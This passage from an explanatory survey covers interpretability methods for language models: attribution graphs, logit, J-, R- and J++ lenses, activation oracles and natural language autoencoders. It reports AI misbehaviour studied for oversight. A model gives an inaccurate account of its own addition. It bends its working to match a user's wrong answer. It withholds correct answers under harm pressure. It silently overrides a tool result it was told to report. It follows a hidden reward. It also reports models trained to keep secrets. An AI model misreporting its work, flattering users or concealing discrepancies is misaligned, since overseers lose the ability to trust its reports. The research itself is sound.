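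The Kobe Bryant experiment had already shown that California mattered to a similar answer. The graph also shows how the features are connected. Dallas led to Texas, and Texas, combined with the request for a capital, led to Austin.

### When the model's account differs from the trace

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main parallel routes. One combines rough values, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total of about 92. The other works with last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the rough total with the last digit to get 95.

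The "6 + 9" feature is needed because no single feature could detect a given sum in one step. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. The model avoids this problem by first detecting particular pairs of digits, like entries in an addition table.

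When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened while the rough-size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which still had the right tens digit. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but they warned against reading much into this, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

The same feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to write the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and for volume 36 the last digits, 9 and 6, add to a number ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the predicted year became 1998.

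They then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is partly right, because one route combines the last digits, but they found no carrying in the graph. The model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written. It learned its own method through training that rewarded correct predictions, and nothing in that process required the method to match the explanation.

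The model gave its explanation about carrying after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that a model wrote before answering. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the root of 64, as its text implied. On another, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by the 5 it would later multiply by, so that its result would match the user's. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

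The hint experiments could show only that a hint had changed a model's answer. This graph showed how the hint changed the answer in a single response. But Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they would find, which an auditor usually wouldn't have. The graph also didn't show why the model used the user's answer at all, because that depended on attention.

### What fixed attention leaves unexplained

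An attribution graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention selected that token. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits how attention found it. In small models that researchers have studied closely, attention picks out "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word.

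Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the model answered (B), for 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)" but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph for the two sentences about lying might trace a "lying" feature back to earlier tokens without showing why the model connected the lie with one speaker and not the other.

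Explaining attention requires a further method. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. A head computes one vector, the query, for the current token and another, the key, for each token it could attend to. To score a token, the head multiplies the matching entries of the query and that token's key, then adds the products. The higher the score, the more information the head takes from that token. The query and the key are each sums of contributions from features, so the score can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. With 235 features active at each token, there are about 55,000 pairs for a single head.

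### Wrong answers under harm pressure

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) used such pairs to study a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds a correct answer. The researchers put together 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they placed a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

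In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads find the right option. A feature at the current token represents the need to answer such a question. It pairs with a "correct answer" feature on the right option and raises that option's score. The researchers considered three ways the harmful statement could interfere with this.

After a harmful statement, the "correct answer" feature was weaker, but it was still stronger on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. This suggests that the model had not usually come to represent the wrong option as correct. The heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option, which doesn't fit the other possible explanation, that they still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice.

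The remaining explanation was interference with attention, and one refusal feature stood out. The researchers called it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative. Steering this one feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only its effect on the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers, which is strong evidence that it works through attention.

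"Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, which the researchers had expected it to counteract directly. Instead, it lowered the score of tokens where harm-detection features were active. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

Strengthening the harm-detection feature on the wrong option, so that both options looked harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. If the account were complete, suppressing that feature on the right option should also have helped, but it didn't do so reliably. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers and features. They also found that parts of the activation missing from their dictionary interacted with "refuse and redirect". They describe the work as preliminary.

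The trace suggests something less deliberate than a decision to deceive the user, which a reader might have inferred from a list of features showing "correct answer" and "refuse and redirect" active together. A model intentionally choosing the wrong option should have scored close to zero, but this one scored 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often receiving slightly more. The effect seems to depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant, since the base model, without that training, still answered every question correctly.

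### How often tracing succeeds

The published graphs were selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even in these cases the graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model did.

Unusual prompts are particularly difficult to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. This is a problem for oversight because people often disguise requests this way to get around a model's safeguards.

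A graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress them, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the model makes up a fact about someone whose name it recognises, the cause may be that the "can't answer" features are inactive when they should be active. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing the prompts about Jordan and Batkin. An ordinary graph for either prompt would show only active features.

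Even when a graph is readable, understanding it takes time. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says it takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

Each graph explains a single output token, and a chain of thought may have thousands. At one to two hours per graph, reading a graph for every token in a 2,000-token chain of thought would take at least a year of full-time work. An overseer would trace only a few important tokens, but would have to know which ones they were. Each graph also takes all the earlier text as given. If the model's answer depends on a false statement it wrote 500 tokens earlier, the graph for the answer may lead back to that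 statement, but explaining why the model wrote it requires another graph.

These gaps limit what auditors can conclude from finding nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues thought such a result would be only modest evidence that a model is not dangerous, since the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### Making tracing cheaper

Other researchers can now trace small open models without building their own tools. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, computes a graph from ready-made transcoders, displays it in a browser and lets the user test the graph by changing features. Anthropic credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were on Anthropic's fellowship programme. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have also published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the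 features of language models.

Training the transcoders takes a large part of the computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. They estimated 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. Once trained, a transcoder works for any number of prompts.

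Researchers would save more time if they could learn how features are connected in general, without drawing a new graph for each prompt. The simplest measure is the virtual weight between two features, which is how closely the direction that one writes matches the direction that the other reads. But with millions of features, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, even though the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted each virtual weight V from feature i to feature j by how often and how strongly the two are active together:

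adjusted weight = V × (average of aᵢ × aⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

If two features never occur together, the average of their product is zero, and so is the adjusted weight. This removes accidental connections, but it also removes important ones where one feature consistently prevents the other from becoming active.

A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the adjusted weights to improve descriptions of features. Two features for "green" can look alike and both be active on a prompt, even though only one affects the output. Listing the later features each one tends to activate helps tell them apart. These lists made a language model modestly more accurate at predicting which of several features would change the output when steered. An automated auditor could use such predictions to decide which features to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

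## Reading the words a model is ready to say but does not

Attribution graphs are slow to read, and a list of features is useful only if its labels are accurate. A language model already has a set of labels in its vocabulary. In its last step, the model compares its final vector with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same step to an activation from an earlier layer to get a ranked list of tokens.

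### The logit lens

This shortcut has the name logit lens, after "logit", the technical term for a token's score before softmax turns scores into probabilities:

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U is the matrix with one row per token. The result is roughly what the model would output if it skipped its remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of the model, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and late activations already resemble the final vector. In earlier layers, the resulting list of tokens is often meaningless.

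Suppose, in a toy example, that activations have two entries and the row for "spider" in W_U is (1, 0). A middle layer represents the concept in the second entry, so the activation is (0, 3). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. A later layer then adds the second entry to the first, so the final vector is (3, 3) and the score is 3. The logit lens missed the concept in the middle layer because the second entry doesn't affect the score for "spider".

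Another method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output. On questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, the readout tends to show the final answer instead of the step an overseer wants to see.

### Averaging over a thousand prompts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct the logit lens by measuring how activations affect later output. If a researcher raises one entry of an activation very slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. The Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of the final vector changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation.

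In the toy example, adding 1 to either entry of the earlier vector adds 1 to the first entry of the final vector. The second entry of the final vector changes only with the second entry of the earlier one, and by the same amount. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by the activation (0, 3) gives (3, 3), and "spider" gets its score of 3 in the middle layer.

The Jacobian of a real model differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

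J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers every token position t, every position t′ from there onwards, and a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then use on any prompt. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the logit lens with this matrix inserted:

J-lens = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

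Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose a small push along a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in most contexts, and raises the score of "eight" by 2 but only in the one context in fifty that asks about legs. A Jacobian computed only for a prompt about legs would rank "eight" first. In the average, "spider" gets about 0.4 and "eight" gets 0.04, so the readout shows the concept rather than how the model uses it in a particular context.

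A word near the top of the list is therefore one that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts, though the model may never say it in the current one. The method is approximate because it assumes that the effect of a whole activation is a scaled-up version of the effect of a tiny change to it.

### How much of an activation the words cover

The J-lens assigns a direction in activation space to each token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so an unrestricted mixture of these directions could probably reproduce any activation and would explain nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts:

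h(ℓ) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ + remainder, with every c at least 0

Each v is the direction of one token, and each c is the amount of that direction. The J-space is the set of all points that such a sum can equal exactly. An activation's J-space component is the point in that set closest to the activation. The sum looks like an SAE's reconstruction, but the model's vocabulary fixes the directions in advance, and each already has a word attached.

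In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments, about 25 directions typically contributed more than random directions would. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. An SAE with a score that low would be useless for describing the activation, but the J-lens could still be useful if the small part it covers is what matters for reasoning.

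Twenty-five words also represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas, because related words appear together. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". On lists of related words, such as animals, nearly the whole group appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. On lists of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words already read, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words.

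An analyst should read the list of words as a whole. If "fraud" appears among "theft", "court" and "police", the model may be representing crime in general.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider. The model answered "8", and the J-lens readout in the middle layers contained "spider". To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. If the amounts were 4 and 0.5, for example, they would subtract 3.5 units of "spider" and add 3.5 units of "ant". They did this at every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6".

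The "spider" direction might have contained a little of "eight", in which case the swap could have introduced the new answer directly. The researchers checked this by also swapping the answers themselves, at different depths in the model. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before working out the number.

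They repeated the experiment on 50 questions that needed one unspoken step, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The swap made the predicted new answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A separate test checked whether the same swap worked for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if all three calculations use the same representation. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76, or 101 at double strength. Swaps mostly failed where the original word had been only weakly present. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers in a form that doesn't match the directions for those words.

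These swaps show that J-space directions can change an answer, but other parts of the activation might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for the unspoken step in 90 questions without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. Only 10% to 15% of the variance of such a direction lay in the J-space. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the J-space amounts at their original values, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%.

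This is the best evidence for the method. It also means the 10% figure for whole activations badly understates how much silent reasoning the lens can reveal.

### Arithmetic during a copying task

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". In the earlier layers, the readout contained "arithmetic" and "math", followed in later layers by "nine" and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the readout contained "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

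The order in which words appear across the layers shows the order of the calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked "21" first about 71% of the way through the model, "42" at about 79%, and "49" only in the final layers. A list of features from a single layer would have shown at most part of this sequence. Other readouts included the rhyme a model had planned for the end of a line of verse, and the English word "big" while it answered a question in Chinese. Swapping either word for another changed what the model wrote.

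How often a word appears in a model's readouts without being written depends on the instruction. When the models were told to think about a concept while copying text, the word for it often appeared in their readouts, and more often in larger models. With no instruction, it almost never appeared. When the models were told to ignore the concept, the word appeared less often than when they were told to think about it, but more often than with no instruction. Just mentioning the concept sometimes raised the rate nearly as much as asking the model to concentrate on it. A suspicious word in a readout may therefore have come from the prompt, so an auditor should compare the readout with one from a similar prompt that doesn't contain the word.

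### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space to find out what depends on it. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the activation. They left in the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to disrupt its silent reasoning rather than simply stop it from answering.

The results varied widely across 14 kinds of task. Even heavy suppression had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence was grammatical, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and open trivia questions fell well below that of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

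Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that the model stored intermediate results in the text instead. If so, an overseer can look for them in both the text and the J-space, and a model that writes less may leave more of them in the J-space.

The division isn't simply between easy and hard tasks. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question:

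| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

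The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whether or not the task depended on it. The J-lens can therefore show what information a model has, which was Bau's question, without showing which of that information the model uses.

In the opposite case, which is worse for an overseer, the model uses information that never enters the J-space. Claude keeps a running count of the characters in a line to break lines at the right width. While it continued a passage, the readouts contained no numbers, and swapping numbers in the J-space didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65". The model had the count in both cases, but the lens could detect it only when the model had to report it or use it in a new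 way.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", but they acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks these will be. For example, open trivia questions depended on the J-space, but multiple-choice knowledge questions did not.

### The comparison with a workspace in the brain

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes information available for speech and deliberate thought. In this account, many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a small shared store. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job in a language model. If reasoning in several steps has to pass through this small store of words, an overseer who reads it should see most of the steps.

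The model's wiring gives the claim some support. In the middle layers, feed-forward layers amplified J-lens directions by up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not similarly amplify the directions that single neurons write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. The researchers also added the direction for a word, such as "lightning", while the model read a question about whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the word in 54% of cases. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that relay J-space directions best reduced the rate to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't lower it.

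The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they accept many of the parallels, but some of their reservations limit what reading the J-space can reveal. They think the figure of 25 active concepts is too high, because several words may describe one object or scene. They also point out that the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the network does. An overseer therefore can't isolate the reasoning by recording one part of the network.

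A readout may also contain the intermediate results of a calculation without showing how the model reached them. People often give fictitious explanations of their own thinking, and Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, though they say there is still little evidence for this. Their example is Claude's inaccurate account of how it adds.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory says it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model artificial words made by mixing the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this progress but not proof. The result suggests that an auditor reading the middle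 layers could see a single confident interpretation even when the input was ambiguous.

How well the global workspace analogy holds may not matter much for oversight. Nanda argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the J-space clearly picks out something significant, whether or not it resembles such a workspace. He treats it as an approximation to the space the model actually uses for this kind of work. One of Gurnee's results fits this view. In some layers, the SAE features most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified more strongly than the J-lens directions, so those features may be closer to the model's own representations.

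### What a list of words leaves out

An SAE's dictionary takes a lot of compute to train and needs a label for every feature, while the J-lens needs one matrix per layer and takes its labels from the vocabulary. The J-lens also leaves out most SAE features, which lie largely outside the J-space and are mainly about grammar and bookkeeping. This should make an intermediate step easier to find than in a full list of features.

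But the lens can show only concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Some concepts may have no obvious word. Gurnee and colleagues have tried deriving directions for longer phrases, which they expect can be improved. They also found readouts they couldn't interpret, and don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise.

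The readouts are useful from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. Nearly all of them are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token.

The most important gap for safety is the large amount of processing outside the J-space. Readouts have contained words such as "fake" and "secretly" in safety tests and in models trained to misbehave, but a model trained heavily enough on a harmful behaviour might carry it out as automatically as it inserts line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

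### The R-lens and the J++ lens

*R-lens* (2026) tries to reduce the noise in the early layers, which researchers suspected came from errors building up as the Jacobian calculation works backwards through many layers. It simplifies the calculation by treating the rescaling factor and part of each feed-forward layer's nonlinear function as constants. Where a layer multiplies two values, the R-lens divides the credit evenly between them. These changes don't affect how the model runs.

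The tests used five kinds of prompt: questions with an unspoken step, questions in other languages, passages that suggest a concept without naming it, misspelt words, and the first lines of rhyming couplets. The score was how often the expected word appeared among the top ten at each layer. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but did better on all the others. The gap grew with model size and was widest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters.

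| Token in the prompt | Expected word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan" (the basketball player) | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | "against" | Ranked first at layer 4 | Never surfaced |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | Ranked first around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000 |

"Japan" at layer 2 could be just an association with "sushi" that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers removed the direction for the unspoken step in 30 questions and measured how much accuracy fell. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. This suggests that at least some of the early words matter to the answer, and that the J-lens itself caused some of the noise in the early layers. Most of these concepts also appear in later J-lens readouts, so the R-lens is more useful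 for tracking when a step happens than for detecting whether it happens.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced in October 2026, builds on this. Some token positions add a lot of noise to the average Jacobian, so the method sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens across their tests. Their summary gives no figures, and they ask readers to treat it as preliminary.

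It is still uncertain how widely these methods work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nanda replicated some of the original findings on an open model. A forum post titled *J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The post's author used at most 150 text sequences, but that may not explain the result, since the lenses released in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* use only 25 prompts each. GPT-2 may be too small. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have a comparable J-space.

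Like the original lens, both newer ones multiply the activation at each layer by one matrix and return a ranked list of tokens. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model connects them, so it is as ambiguous as a list of features.

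## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can state how concepts are connected, which a ranked list of words can't, so researchers have trained language models to take an activation as input and write sentences about it. The risk is that the model can make up a fluent description.

### Asking an oracle

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training that lets it answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one for each of four models. The researcher writes a question in ordinary English, such as whether a review is positive, and puts one placeholder token in front of it for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation to the oracle's own vector at the placeholder:

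h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's vector, v is the activation under study, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations of different sizes have a similar influence on the oracle.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, a hidden instruction gave an assistant a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle had to answer a question about the assistant's tone. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. In the rest, it had to reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the activations.

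Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. This rate is low, but the word appeared nowhere in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model of this kind.

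The training data limits what an oracle can learn, because someone has to know the right answer to every training question. The answers are easy to get for questions about the language of a text or the instruction behind a conversation, but nobody has a collection of activations labelled with what a model was planning. An oracle can also do well in training by recovering the nearby text from the activation and answering from that, as any reader of the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this confound text inversion. It suggests training on better conversations, text the model wrote itself, and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

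The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the loan model represents an applicant as a woman, the oracle can guess, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that simple rewordings of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

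### A description that has to work in reverse

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in the same paper, needs neither a question nor a labelled answer. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages about that activation. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer the activation came from, reads only these passages. A learned matrix and offset then convert the reconstructor's own last activation into an estimate of the original.

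Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The original activation is h, the verbalizer's text is z, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h. E is the average over many activations and texts. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If always guessing the average activation gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the NLA's fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

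An untrained copy writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore started by training both models on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one up to the cut, asking it to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

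The rest of the training used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote descriptions of each activation and earned more reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate came to the original. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. Because nothing in the loss requires readable text, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its earlier writing style. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each takes activations from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

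Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture more than the topic. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and had a judge model answer questions about a passage using only an NLA's description. The judge saw either the description of that passage or the description of a very similar passage with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". It typically gave the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right description as with the other one, up from about 2 to 3 times after the warm start. The questions also covered properties such as sentiment and tense, so these figures don't measure relations alone.

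### The ignored tool result

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its software tools. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's system prompt included a note that users couldn't see tool results and an instruction to report those results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

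Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this response with an NLA and then with an attribution graph.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | 491, with no mention of 492 | Whether the model overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or concealed it |
| The NLA's descriptions | An answer of 491 worked out in advance, which the model goes back to; references to deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where it gives the wrong report | Whether the descriptions are true |
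| The attribution graph | Features for "ends in 91", active on the original problem, which outweigh a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result | Why the model attended more strongly to its own answer, and why it didn't mention the other one |

The graph supports the central claim in the NLA's descriptions. The model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and when it wrote its answer, it drew on both its own number and the tool's, but more on its own. An overseer who saw only the output could not have told whether the model had read the tool's result.

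The references to deception are harder to interpret. If the model had planned to deceive the user, such references should have appeared before it gave the answer, but the NLA's descriptions of the preceding tokens contained none. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the mismatch as it wrote, not carrying out a plan. This is the most natural reading, but it assumes the NLA missed nothing earlier, and NLAs do miss things. In a different test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of the tokens next to that remark contained no sign of suspicion.

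### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one estimate from the other:

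Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then scaled this difference to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activation at the line break. At high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

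The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description of the code's last token, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. The edit only changed the reward to a penalty, so the steering must have affected something before the choice of number.

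Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this a latent belief about the situation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the result shows only that the state influences the choice. The difference vector may work like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised, and a stored instruction or a tendency towards a certain output would respond to it in the same way. The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

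Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. False statements that appear in both versions of a description should largely cancel out in the subtraction. The description of the couplet included a line about painting in a white jacket, which was not in the prompt, but the steering still worked. A successful edit is therefore good evidence for the words the researcher changed, but not for the rest of the text.

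The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a private code, in which ordinary words have meanings no reader could guess. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. But the descriptions from some early NLAs trained without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising, and the researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code.

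### Readings of evaluation awareness

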